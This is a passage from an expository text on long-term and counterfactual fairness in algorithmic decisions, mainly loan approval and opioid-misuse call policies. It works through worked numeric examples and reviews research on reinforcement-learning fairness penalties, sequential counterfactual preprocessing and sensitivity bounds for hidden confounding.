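Lear and Zhang tested their policies on a simulated bank, using software that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues had released in 2020. In each round, the simulator draws an applicant's group, a score from that group's distribution, whether the applicant would repay and a drift of −1, 0 or 1. The drift stands for changes in the score that have nothing to do with the loan. The policy does not see the drift or whether the applicant would repay. The score then changes as follows:

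| Decision and result | New score |
|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | Old score + drift + 1 |
| Approved and defaulted | Old score + drift − 1 |
| Refused | Old score + drift |

They used three settings. In the first two, s− starts with lower scores on average, and repayment probabilities come from models fitted to real loan data. Setting 1 uses the Home Credit Default Risk dataset, and Setting 2 uses data from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. In Setting 3, both groups start with the same scores, but s− is more likely to drift down and less likely to drift up.

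Lear and Zhang compared PPO-C, the policy trained with only the parity penalty, and PPO-Cb, which adds the benefit penalty, with three other policies. Plain PPO is trained only to maximise profit. A-PPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, aims at equal opportunity. F-PPO-L comes from *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024), which defines long-term fairness as equal distributions of qualifications. F-PPO-L penalises the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that people in one group would have to move to reproduce the other's distribution. Because results varied widely between training runs, Lear and Zhang averaged several runs of each method.

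PPO-C and PPO-Cb had smaller gain disparities than all three competitors in every setting. This shows that the penalty works, but the result is unsurprising because the other methods had different goals. PPO-Cb did better than PPO-C in Setting 1 and about as well in the other two.

The Wasserstein distances are more informative, because F-PPO-L was trained to reduce them. With the unequal start included, PPO-C and PPO-Cb ended with smaller distances than the other methods in Settings 1 and 2, where the groups start unequal. Parity does not guarantee this. In the earlier example with equal averages, where 58 per cent of s− were at level 3 and the rest at level 1, the Wasserstein distance would still be 0.3 of a level, half the original 0.6. In the simulations, though, making up the difference in averages also brought the distributions closer together.

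PPO-C's profits were fairly close to the competitors'. The benefit penalty tended to lower profits, although PPO-Cb still made a reasonable profit in Setting 2, where A-PPO performed poorly. A-PPO did better in tests by Yu and colleagues, who used the same kind of simulator with seven score levels. It earned more there than a hand-designed rule for equalising opportunity, even though that rule had access to the true repayment probabilities. The ranking of methods by profit evidently depends on the simulated population.

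Training changed the direct effect much more than the indirect one. Raising the weight on Λ improved benefit fairness and reduced the direct effect, as the theory predicts when benefits are similar in the two groups.

The simulator has no confounding by design, so the experiments don't test the assumption that there is none. With real records, a policy trained to offset 7.8 when the attribute caused only 4.8 would overcompensate by 3.0 under the paper's definition, and no one could detect the error from these results.

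A real lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot easily estimate the benefit of a loan at score levels where it rarely lends. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the same problem when the fairness goal is equal opportunity. In a simulated lending market with ten score levels, its method was as fair as one given every applicant's true outcome, and earned a higher reward.

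### When applicants and profits respond

In Lear and Zhang's simulator, people keep applying however often the bank refuses them. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which a group that is often refused gradually stops applying. They compared policies trained for equal opportunity with policies trained to equalise the groups' average wealth.

The equal-opportunity policy met its target early, after which the penalty had no effect and the policy behaved like one trained only to maximise profit. Under this policy, between 15 and 26 per cent of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. A penalty on the difference in wealth closed the gap while keeping two thirds of the maximum profit, and nearly everyone received a loan.

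These results support measuring fairness by what happens to people, as qualification gain parity does. But in this simulator a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so generous lending can hurt only the lender. In Liu and colleagues' model, where defaults lower scores, the same lending could harm the group it was meant to help.

Fairer lending may pay for itself. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, consider a lender that chooses a policy using today's data and then lends to the population that results from that choice. At the lender's break-even point, approving an applicant costs it no more today than refusing. If approval also leaves applicants from the disadvantaged group in a state that costs the lender less next time than refusal would have, approving a few more of them at that point costs almost nothing now and saves money later.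 The fairer policy is then also better for the lender once the weight on fairness passes some threshold.

This result applies to a form of fairness that never lowers either group's approval rate. If the lender equalises the groups partly by approving fewer members of s+, its savings on s− must also exceed its extra losses on s+. Qualification gain parity can also involve approving fewer members of s+, so a similar condition may apply to it.

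Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a lender's results can improve without borrowers being better off. If the lender measures its loss by how often it misjudges applicants, it can reduce that loss by pushing people into a position where they are almost certain to default, because they become easy to classify. Tracking each group's qualification gains separately would reveal this harm even if both groups lost the same amount, in which case the difference between their gains would be zero.

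## Training a policy whose decisions do not depend on the attribute

A lender may have to treat customers differently by group to reach qualification gain parity. The same counterfactual scores can also be used to train a policy under which each customer would get the same decision if their attribute had been different. For a single decision, Kusner and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness. It is harder to achieve with repeated loans, because last year's loan affects this year's score and the attribute may have influenced both.

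### Counterfactual fairness over several rounds

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, extended the criterion to repeated decisions. In round t, the lender knows a customer's attribute s, past and present scores, and earlier decisions. From this history it infers the customer's background variables, U. The policy is counterfactually fair if, in every round, for every decision d and every alternative value s′,

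P(D_s′(U) = d) = P(D_s(U) = d)

Here D_s′(U) is the decision the policy would have made in this round if the customer's attribute had been s′ and the earlier decisions had stayed the same. The definition also assumes that the history determines U exactly. Scores in points can meet this condition, but the three-level table cannot, because many customers tie.

Wang and colleagues hold past decisions fixed in the counterfactual, on the grounds that nobody can undo them. Suppose a loan raises a customer's next score by 30 points on average, and last year's loan officer refused a customer in s− whom he would have approved in s+. If last year's decision could also change in the counterfactual, the customer's score in s+ would include those 30 points, and whether this year's policy was fair would depend on how last year's officer made decisions.

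The definition does not correct the effects of past injustices. The refused customer lacks the 30 points in both versions of the comparison, and a new policy may refuse them again for that reason without violating the definition. Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter definition, which requires the same decision whatever the earlier decisions had been. A policy that meets it cannot use what actually happened to the customer, so it gets a lower reward.

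### Building the new data one round at a time

Wang and colleagues change the data before training but not the training method. They estimate what each person's state would have been under every value of the attribute, and give the policy all of these estimates in place of the observed state. With two groups, the policy receives a pair of scores for each person.

Take Maya, the applicant in s− with a score of 590. Under the earlier equation, X₁ = 620 + 60·S + U₁, her score in s+ would have been 650, so her first pair is (590, 650). Suppose the next year's score follows

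X₂ = 300 + 0.5·X₁ + 20·S + 30·D₁ + U₂

where D₁ is 1 if the lender approved a loan in the first year. Maya got a loan and now scores 635. The lender computes her second pair in three steps:

1. Predict her score from her actual history: 300 + 295 + 0 + 30 = 625. Her residual is 635 − 625 = 10.
2. Predict the score for s+ from her counterfactual first score and the same loan: 300 + 325 + 20 + 30 = 675.
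3. Add her residual, which gives 685.

Her second pair is (635, 685). The second step needs the 650 from the first year, so the lender has to process the rounds in order and store each customer's latest pair for the next decision.

A customer in s+ who scored 650, got a loan and then scored 685 has the same two pairs as Maya. A policy that takes only the pairs as input treats them alike. For instance, a rule that approves anyone whose latest pair averages at least 650 approves both. The lender still has to know each customer's group to compute the pairs, just as the car insurer needed to know a driver's race to subtract its effect.

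Methods designed for a single decision give wrong results here. Suppose that 80 per cent of s+ and 40 per cent of s− got loans in the first year, and that the average second-year scores are then 684 and 622. An analyst who added the difference of 62 to Maya's score would estimate her score in s+ as 697. But 12 of those 62 points come from the higher loan rate in s+, which should not raise Maya's score because she already had a loan.

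The method treats rewards similarly. If Maya's loan earned the lender 100 dollars and would have earned 150 had she belonged to s+, the lender weights the two amounts by the groups' shares of the population and records 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 150 = 130 dollars. This averaging matters for profit, because a policy without access to a customer's group should plan for the average result. Fairness does not require it, since the reward is not an input to the policy's decisions.

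The lender can then train a policy with ordinary software. Wang and colleagues use fitted Q iteration, which estimates the total future reward of each decision by repeated regression on past records. They prove that any policy based on the true pairs is counterfactually fair. If scores change by the same rules over time, the best policy of this kind needs only the latest pair. In their simulations, a policy with access to all the data, including the attribute, achieved a higher reward. They suggest that a lender unwilling to give up that much reward could mix the two policies.

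### From residuals to ranks

Adding Maya's residual of 10 to the prediction for s+ assumes that her luck would have added the same number of points in either group. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption and use quantile matching in every round. They rank each person among people with the same attribute, previous state and previous decision.

Suppose that second-year scores are normally distributed around their predictions, with a standard deviation of 30 in s− and 15 in s+. Maya is 10 points above her prediction, which is a third of a standard deviation in s−. The same fraction in s+ is 5 points, so her counterfactual score is 680 instead of 685. If the spreads were equal, the two methods would agree.

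Zhang and colleagues assume that the score strictly increases with a single background variable. They find this plausible when the variable is a patient's actual pain and the score is the pain the patient reports. They find it less plausible when the same hidden factor could raise one group's scores and lower the other's.

In the simulations with non-additive noise, the quantile method gave fairer policies than the additive method, whose results were unstable. With additive noise, the two did about equally well. The quantile method needs more from the data because it estimates a whole range of ranks, while the additive method estimates only an average. In one simulation, 8.5 per cent of the policy's decisions changed with the attribute when the analysts estimated only nine ranks, and 4.4 per cent when they estimated 99. The quantile method also usually needs separate models for each component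 of the state, which could make it slow for a lender with many variables. On a problem with two components, it took slightly less computing time than the additive method, which used a neural network.

### How an early error carries forward

Each counterfactual state is an input to the next, so a mistake in the first round affects later rounds. Suppose the lender overestimates the attribute's first-year effect at 80 points and puts Maya's first score in s+ at 670. Her estimated second score in s+ is then 10 points too high, at 695, even if the lender knows the second equation perfectly.

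Zhang and colleagues bound the error in the quantile method by a rule of this form:

M_t = e + L·M_{t−1}

M_t is the largest possible error in round t, e covers the new errors in estimating ranks and distributions, and L limits how strongly one state affects the next. In Maya's equation, L is 0.5. With a first error of 20 points and new errors of up to 4 points a round, the bound falls to 14, 11 and 9.5 over the next three rounds. If L were 1.2, it would rise to 28, 38 and 49. The earlier guarantees for the additive method assumed a constant limit on these errors. Zhang and colleagues consider that assumption restrictive because errors can accumulate.

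Accumulation did no visible harm in the researchers' simulations. When they lengthened the histories from 10 rounds to 100, the share of decisions that changed with the attribute fell slightly. They suggest this is because longer histories also supplied more data for estimating the distributions. A real lender would get this benefit only if scores kept changing by the same rules throughout.

### The opioid-misuse study

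Both teams applied their methods to 12 weeks of records on 207 patients in PowerED, the programme for patients at risk of misusing opioids. The automated calls lasted up to 10 minutes and the counsellor's calls 20. The state consists of two weekly scores, for pain and for how much it interferes with daily life. The reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported score for risky use of opioid medication.

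Zhang and colleagues trained new policies on these records but did not try them on patients. They used four fifths of the patients for training and the rest for evaluation, and repeated the analysis 50 times with different random seeds. The table shows the average share of decisions that would change with each attribute. For education and sex, it also gives the policy values, which are estimated total rewards with later weeks counting for less. The standard deviations in brackets measure the spread between runs.

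| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age | Value (education) | Value (sex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, including the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 57.25 (0.56) | 57.49 (0.52) |
| Attribute omitted | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 57.38 (0.54) | 57.49 (0.54) |
| Additive method | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 57.28 (0.56) | 57.37 (0.57) |
| Quantile method | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 57.27 (0.51) | 57.28 (0.55) |
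| Random choice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 57.04 (0.46) | 57.02 (0.52) |

Most of the improvement comes from omitting the attribute. For education, omission cuts the share of changed decisions from 0.45 to 0.17, and the quantile method cuts it further to 0.11. For sex, the quantile method does slightly worse than omission, with a share of 0.09 compared with 0.06. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little to do with the pain scores, in which case omitting it would remove most of the unfairness and the quantile method would mainly add estimation error. Two single-decision methods, adapted to this setting, do about as well as omission for education, at 0.16 and 0.17, and worse for sex, at 0.14.

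In the education analysis, the best policy's value is 0.34 higher than that of random choice, which is less than one standard deviation. Requiring fairness may have barely lowered the policy value here, but these records provide little evidence that choosing calls carefully helped patients at all.

The unfairness figures have a deeper problem, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not observe what a patient's pain scores would have been with a different education or sex, so they estimated those scores by quantile matching, which they also used to prepare the data for their policy. If the policy and the evaluation used identical estimates, the measured unfairness would be close to zero by construction, even if quantile matching were wrong for these patients. The estimates differ because the researchers fitted one model to the training patients and the other to all patients.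 A score of 0.11 may therefore partly reflect differences between two fits of the same kind of model.

The earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues, which used a neural network to generate the counterfactuals, produced different figures for the same 207 patients. For education, it found shares of 0.44 with all data, 0.10 with education omitted and 0.06 with the additive method. For ethnicity, the additive method did better than omission (0.16 against 0.21), but in the later analysis it did slightly worse (0.18 against 0.17). The implementations differed in other ways too, but the ranking for ethnicity is weak evidence because it reversed between two analyses of the same dataset.

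A simulation avoids some of the circularity because its true counterfactuals are known. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to the opioid records, generated artificial patients from it, and evaluated the policies on 10,000 of them. For education, the shares were 0.168 with the attribute omitted, 0.133 with the additive method and 0.109 with the quantile method, which supports the earlier ranking. For ethnicity, omission did better, at 0.083, than the additive method (0.125) or the quantile method (0.091). The values were also much more precise in the simulation. In the education analysis, the quantile policy kept about 86 per cent of the full-data policy's advantage over random choice. But these results describe patients who behave as the fitted model assumes.

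Confounding could also bias the comparison between groups. A poor childhood could shorten a person's education and damage their health, and both methods would then count some of its effect as an effect of education. By contrast, no hidden factor could have influenced both the choice of call and the patient's later pain, because software chose the calls from recorded information alone.

### Why equal treatment can leave the gap open

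A policy that meets this criterion gives each person the same loans whatever their attribute. In Maya's equation, a loan adds 30 points in either group, so it cancels when one compares her two scores. What remains is

next gap = 0.5 × present gap + 20

Starting from 60 points, the gap falls to 50, 45 and 42.5, and settles at 40. No lending policy whose decisions would be the same in either group can bring it lower. The 20 points represent whatever continues to hold s− back outside the bank, such as discrimination by employers.

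A lender that did use the attribute could close the gap. If it lent to everyone in s− and nobody in s+, the gap would be 20 after one round and zero after two. To keep the gap at zero, the lender would have to keep the loan rate in s− about 67 percentage points above the rate in s+, for instance 100 per cent against 33 per cent, for as long as the outside disadvantage lasted.

Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, explain the conflict with a causal graph. The attribute affects a later score partly through the lender's decisions and partly through other paths. A new policy can change only the effects that pass through decisions, so to close the gap it has to make them cancel the other effects. Restricting the attribute's influence on decisions limits how much the policy can cancel. Hu and colleagues conclude from the graph that a lender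 may not always be able to close the gap by changing its decisions alone. They leave a full analysis of when a lender can do so to later work.

Their restriction is weaker than counterfactual fairness because it rules out only a direct effect of the attribute on the decision. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score below 650, and scores have a standard deviation of 60 in both groups. About 69 per cent of s− and 31 per cent of s+ would get loans, and the gap after one round would be 38.5 instead of 50. The rule doesn't use the attribute, but it still violates counterfactual fairness, since an applicant in s− with a score of 600 gets a loan but would have scored 660 in s+ and been refused.

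Hu and colleagues pursue both aims by training a policy on a weighted sum of three penalties: for the distance between the groups' later qualifications, for direct discrimination in each round, and for inaccurate decisions. On simulated loan data and on data built from Taiwanese credit records, their policy produced less of both kinds of unfairness than policies trained for demographic parity or equal opportunity, but it was less accurate. Someone still has to set the weights, which determine how much direct discrimination is accepted in exchange for a smaller gap in qualifications.

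The conflict depends on the environment. Without the 20 points of continuing disadvantage, Maya's gap would halve every round under any counterfactually fair policy. Equal treatment can also close a gap if it helps the disadvantaged group more. If a loan were worth 50 points in s− and 30 in s+, lending to everyone would offset the 20 points exactly. *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning for groups living under different conditions, uses causal models to look for the sources of such inequality. A lender would need to know those sources before deciding whether equal treatment is enough.

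Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, separate fairness in actions from fairness in outcomes. In their counterfactual version, the first requires that a person's chance of a loan not depend on the attribute, and the second that the expected benefit not depend on it. Suppose a person has the same chance p of a loan in both groups. If s+ would be ahead by A points with the loan and by B points without it, the expected difference is

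p·A + (1 − p)·B

For Maya in the second year, A and B are both 50, so no value of p makes the expected outcomes equal. If A were −25, so that the loan put s− ahead, a p of two thirds would make them equal. A policy can be fair in both senses only if A and B have opposite signs or at least one is zero.

In data from a job-training programme, Bian and colleagues found that one demographic group was nearly 20 per cent less likely to secure an internship than another. They note that this gap can arise even when a programme admits people equally, because some participants lack transport, have to care for relatives or run out of money before they finish.

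## Testing how far the estimates depend on their assumptions

The lender has a difference between the groups, 7.8 or 4.8 on the cubic scale, and a counterfactual score for each applicant. These two results depend on different assumptions, so a check can invalidate one without affecting the other. An analyst would start with the assumptions that the records could disprove and finish with those that no data could. The table is based on the assumption that both groups share one additive gain function.

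| Assumption that fails | G_s+ − G_s− | Individual gains |
|---|---|---|
| An independence that the graph implies | Changes only if the adjustment was wrong | Usually change |
| The presence or direction of an arrow | Changes if the arrow determines what to adjust for | Change |
| No hidden cause of both attribute and score | Changes | Change |
| No hidden cause of two qualifications | Stays the same | Can change |
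| The structural equations, with the groups' distributions correct | Stays the same | Change |

### Independences that the graph implies

An arrow missing from the graph implies a pattern in the data. The lender's graph has no arrow from region of birth to neighbourhood, so region affects neighbourhood only through the attribute. Members of s+ from prosperous and poor regions should therefore be equally likely to live in a good neighbourhood, and in the earlier example 70 per cent of both groups do. If the records had instead shown 80 per cent of the 400 from prosperous regions and 50 per cent of the 200 from poor ones, the overall share would still be 70 per cent, but the graph would be wrong.

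The lender would then add an arrow from region to neighbourhood. The adjusted gap would still be 4.8, because comparing people from the same region still blocks every back-door path. But the lender would have to recalculate the direct and indirect effects, and the score of any applicant whose counterfactual neighbourhood it had predicted without region.

A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, such as S → X, implies no independences, so no test of this kind can reject it. Passing a test also does not rule out hidden variables. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, generated 50,000 artificial records from a graph with no hidden confounders and ran a standard search algorithm on them. The algorithm correctly found no arrow between the confounder and the mediator, but even with some background knowledge added,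 it could not rule out hidden causes shared by the attribute, the outcome and the other variables.

### Several graphs that fit the same records

Different graphs can imply the same independences. If A and C are independent among people with the same B, the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all fit, but A affects C only in the first. If A is an attribute fixed at birth, timing rules out the other two. In most real cases, more than one graph remains possible.

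Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, built an audit around this problem. They draw many random samples from the training records, with replacement, and run an algorithm on each sample that searches for causal graphs. They list every graph that the results allow, fit equations to each one and compute everybody's counterfactuals under all of them. The audit reports how the share of switched decisions varies between graphs. It also measures how much the graphs disagree. An arrow that appears in a share p of them contributes

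−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the average over all arrows is 0 if the graphs agree completely and 1 if every arrow appears in half of them.

The first test used 100 samples and 1,000 artificial records with a binary attribute and two features. The table shows results for a logistic regression that did not use the attribute. The third column gives the share of people with a negative prediction who would have had a positive one if their attribute had been 1 instead of 0.

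| What the analyst tells the algorithm | Disagreement | Average share that switch | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
| The attribute comes before both features | 0.37 | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| The attribute does not affect the first feature | 0.54 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |
| The attribute does not affect the second feature | 0.83 | 0.184 | 0 to 0.592 |

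The same classifier looks clearly unfair when the analyst puts the attribute first, and clearly fair when the analyst rules out the attribute's effect on the first feature. A narrow range of estimates shows only that the graphs agree once the analyst has imposed a rule. Valério and colleagues suggest that rising disagreement among the graphs is a sign that the data do not support a new rule. Disagreement rose here from 0.37 to 0.54 overall, but it fell from 0.37 to 0.26 for arrows among the attribute and the variables it affects, which matter most to the audit.

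They then audited classifiers trained on the COMPAS records of 6,150 defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. The classifiers did not use race. When the analysts specified that race, age and sex came before all other variables, the number of graphs fell from 1,061 to 352. Changing white defendants' race to African-American would have turned between 27 and 42 per cent of their "will not reoffend" predictions into "will reoffend", depending on the classifier. These figures varied by less than five percentage points across the graphs.

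In the Adult income data, the audit found no clear discrimination without an ordering of this kind, but with one it confidently found unfairness to women. Disagreement rose there too, from 0.50 to 0.67. Valério and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of unrealistic arrows that the algorithm had produced with confidence. A rise can therefore count against a rule or show that the rule removed some confident mistakes, and the analyst has to judge which.

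The audit assumes that there are no hidden variables. Rho and colleagues allowed for them in their study of COMPAS and arrived at a graph in which race had no causal path to the score. Under that graph, the whole racial gap, which they put at 23 to 28 percentage points, was spurious, and the score was counterfactually fair with respect to race. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Rho and colleagues studied the COMPAS score itself rather than new classifiers. But the graphs differ on whether race affects a defendant's criminal record, and whether an audit finds discrimination depends on that difference.

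### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Suppose the graph is right except for one unrecorded trait. A share p₊ of s+ and p₋ of s− have it. It adds b to a person's φ in either group, and the attribute adds τ. If c is the average φ for members of s− without the trait, then

average in s+ = c + τ + b·p₊

average in s− = c + b·p₋

gap = τ + b(p₊ − p₋)

The spurious part of the gap is the trait's effect on φ times the difference in the trait's prevalence between s+ and s−. Region of birth fits this formula. Being born in a prosperous region adds 7.2 to φ, and two thirds of s+ but only a quarter of s− come from such regions. The difference in prevalence is 5/12, so the spurious part of the gap is 7.2 × 5/12 = 3.0.

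With the same difference in prevalence, a trait would need an effect of 7.8 ÷ (5/12) = 18.7 to explain away the whole gap of 7.8. No effect can exceed 26, because φ runs from 1 to 27. To explain away the gap of 4.8 that remains after adjusting for region, the difference in prevalence has to exist among people from the same region.

| Difference in prevalence | Effect needed to explain 7.8 | Effect needed to explain 4.8 |
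|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Impossible (39.0) | 24.0 |
| 0.3 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| 5/12 | 18.7 | 11.5 |
| 0.6 | 13.0 | 8.0 |

An effect of 18.7 is 2.6 times that of region. A trait with region's exact prevalences could not have an effect that large, because people with the trait would need an average φ of 22.34, and the highest-scoring two thirds of s+ average only 22.25. A rarer trait, which half of s+ and a twelfth of s− had, still could. Explaining the remaining 4.8 takes an effect only 1.6 times that of region. Family wealth at birth might have an effect nearly that large, so the lender should be less confident that the attribute caused any of the 4.8 than it is that region cannot explain the full 7.8.

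If a hidden confounder of this kind accounts for 3.0 of the gap, members of s− would gain 4.8 on average from a change of attribute instead of 7.8, so the lender must have overestimated some of their individual gains.

### Correlated errors between qualifications

Calculations like this go back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, adapted the idea to models with several qualifications, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus an error. Their method compares two versions of the analyst's model:

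1. Model A takes the errors to be independent. The analyst fits it, computes everyone's residuals and trains a predictor on them, which is counterfactually fair if Model A is right.
2. Model B has the same arrows but lets the errors correlate, up to a chosen limit. The analyst fits it to the same records and uses it to generate each person's counterfactual qualifications.
3. The analyst feeds these into Model A's predictor and averages the squared change in the predictions.

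With two qualifications, the worst case is at the limit. With more than two, an algorithm has to search for the worst case, because some combinations of correlations are impossible. For example, a variable cannot have a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others that are uncorrelated with each other.

Kilbertus and colleagues tried the method on the law school data, with race as the attribute, and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. For the survey, they predicted health from race and from satisfaction with the job, manager and organisation. In both cases, unfairness jumped at small correlations, changed slowly, then rose again near the top of the range. They suspected that a slight misfit of the model caused the jump in the law school data and that numerical instability caused the final rise.

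The fair predictor scored better at every correlation than ordinary predictors trained with or without race. But the comparison is not like for like, because the researchers scored the ordinary predictors by their squared distance from the fair predictor's output, not by how much their predictions changed when a person's race changed.

The method also leaves out the confounding that matters most to the lender, which is between the attribute and the qualifications. It links only the errors of two qualifications, so the groups' averages under do(s) stay the same. In the simplest linear case, even the predictor stays fair. Suppose the attribute adds 1 to college grades and 1 directly to an entrance score, and each unit of grades adds 0.5 to the entrance score. The attribute's total effect on the entrance score is then 1.5. If the errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.4, Model A will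 wrongly estimate the effect of grades as 0.9 and the direct effect of the attribute as 0.6. These two mistakes cancel because 0.6 + 0.9 is still 1.5, so changing the attribute leaves the residuals unchanged. They may not cancel if the analyst omits the direct arrow, or if the fitting method shrinks coefficients towards zero, as the one in the paper does.

### Bounds when the attribute itself is confounded

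In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) allow for hidden causes that the attribute shares with the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders, and do not assume additive errors. A parameter Γ limits how strongly hidden traits can be linked to the attribute. With two groups, Γ = 2 means that no hidden trait can more than double a person's odds of belonging to s+ or reduce them by more than half. From this limit they derive upper and lower bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and train a neural network whose worst-case effects stay below a chosen threshold.

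The same restriction gives bounds on the lender's unadjusted gap. The lender doesn't know what scores the 400 members of s− would have had in s+, or what scores the 600 members of s+ would have had in s−. Without confounding, the missing scores would follow the other group's recorded distribution. With Γ = 2, any part of that distribution can count for between half and twice as much, so the gap could be anywhere from 2.0 to 12.2.

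At Γ = 2.5 the range reaches zero. If the attribute had no effect, members of s− would have the same scores in s+ as they have now. Their share at level 3 would then be 0.20, which is 2.5 times lower than the 0.50 recorded in s+, and their share at level 1 would be 2.5 times higher.

Region of birth is a stronger predictor of the attribute than that. The odds of belonging to s+ are 1.5 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 in prosperous regions, a factor of 2.7. If the lender had never recorded region, bounds wide enough to allow for it would have included zero, although region explains only 3.0 of the 7.8. The bounds limit only the trait's link to the attribute and allow for its worst possible effect on scores. An analyst who can also defend a limit on that effect should use the simpler formula.

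Schröder and colleagues tested their network on artificial data in which a hidden cause affected both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. The bounds on the direct effect ran from 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary predictor, from 0.05 to 0.06 for one trained to be fair assuming no hidden confounding, and from 0.00 to 0.01 for their network. They also used a survey of American prisoners to predict prison sentences for drug offenders. An ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while theirs predicted similar lengths for both groups. Because the true effects in the prison data are unknown, this second test shows how the method behaves but can't establish whether it is right.

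Rho and colleagues compute bounds without choosing a value of Γ. Their algorithm draws thousands of complete structural models that fit the records and the graph, and computes the fairness measure in each. This is feasible because, when the recorded variables are discrete, a small number of background values can represent any hidden variable, such as 17 values for four yes-or-no variables.

However, the intervals can be wide. For the effect of age on the COMPAS score, the interval for the spurious part spanned 42 percentage points, too wide to support any conclusion. A 95 per cent interval also depends on how often the algorithm draws each kind of model. When several models fit the records equally well, the analyst's starting assumptions determine that frequency, so it is safer to report the full range of the draws as well.

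### Why no experiment can confirm the equations

Even a perfect experiment on the attribute could not determine the coupling, because each participant would have only one observed score. Experiments on every other variable would not help, since they would also never show the same person under two interventions. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) concludes that no observation can refute a claim about how the background noise under one intervention relates to the noise under another. The methods it reviews for learning causal graphs do not need such a claim.

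Some counterfactuals do follow from experiments, and *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) studies which ones. For example, the lender can work out the average φ that members of s− would have in s+. If an experiment put the average under do(s+) at 14.9, and members of s+ average 16.1, then the unknown average m satisfies

14.9 = 0.6 × 16.1 + 0.4 × m

so m is 13.1. This is 4.8 above their recorded 8.3.

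The split between direct and indirect effects is less secure. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) describes a causal model that makes only independence assumptions that experiments could in principle test. This model determines the results of ordinary interventions, but not the direct effects that the lender calculated. Those effects require a stricter model, with 94 more constraints for three binary variables and 32,423 more for four.

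To test the structural equations, the analyst has to change the coupling while keeping the distributions fixed. Varying the coefficients does not do this. In De Lara's trial of doses, multiplying the average response by a constant changes the results an experiment would find, but every patient keeps the same rank, so the coupling stays the same no matter how many coefficients the analyst tries.

Trying a few couplings can also understate the uncertainty. The lender's three gave 60, 55 and 50 per cent for the share of s− who would have been at a higher level in s+. Other couplings that fit the records equally well give anything from 30 to 80 per cent. The share cannot exceed 80 per cent because the 20 per cent of s− already at level 3 cannot rise. It cannot be below 30 per cent because 50 per cent of s+ but only 20 per cent of s− are at level 3, so at least 30 per cent of s− must rise to that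 level.

### Reporting bounds

For a yes-or-no outcome, one unknown number describes every possible coupling, as *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) sets out. Suppose the lender approves only level 3 and nothing confounds the attribute. It would refuse half of all applicants if everyone belonged to s+ and 80 per cent if everyone belonged to s−. Let λ be the share whom it would refuse either way. The share whose decision depends on their attribute is then

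0.5 + 0.8 − 2λ

λ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5, so between 30 and 70 per cent of decisions depend on the attribute. The minimum of 30 per cent corresponds to preserving ranks.

Other information about applicants can narrow the range. In *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compute the limits separately for people with the same recorded characteristics and then average them. They prove that this never widens the range.

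Suppose, with invented figures, that half of each group are first-born children. Among the first-born, 80 per cent would reach level 3 in s+ and 40 per cent in s−. Among the others, 20 per cent would reach it in s+ and none in s−. Then between 40 and 80 per cent of decisions about first-born applicants depend on the attribute, as do exactly 20 per cent of decisions about the others. Taking birth order into account therefore narrows the overall range from 30–70 per cent to 30–50 per cent. The attribute must not affect the characteristics used in this way, and they must predict scores well to be useful.

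### Fairness under several models at once

A lender may need a decision rule as well as a range of estimates. It cannot require exact counterfactual fairness under every plausible model, because each model adds constraints and eventually the only rule left gives everyone the same chance of a loan. The independent coupling alone leaves only that rule, because it allows any level in one group to be paired with any level in the other.

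In 2017, Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide*, relaxed the requirement. A prediction may change by up to ε when the attribute changes, and if the counterfactual is uncertain, it may exceed this limit with probability at most δ. During training, each candidate model j adds a penalty for every person i:

max(0, |f(x_i) − f(x_i′ under model j)| − ε)

Here f is the prediction, which may also use the attribute, and x_i′ is the person's counterfactual qualification. The penalty is zero if the prediction stays within the limit.

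Suppose belonging to s+ adds 60 points to Maya's score of 590 under one model and 50 under another. If the lender subtracts 60 points from the scores of s+, her adjusted score would be the same in both groups under the first model but 10 points lower in s+ under the second. If it subtracts 55, her adjusted scores in the two groups would differ by 5 points under either model, so the rule meets a limit of ε = 5 whichever model is true.

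Russell and colleagues reject averaging the models' predictions, weighted by each model's probability. The average could be badly unfair to someone under one model, or even under all of them, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

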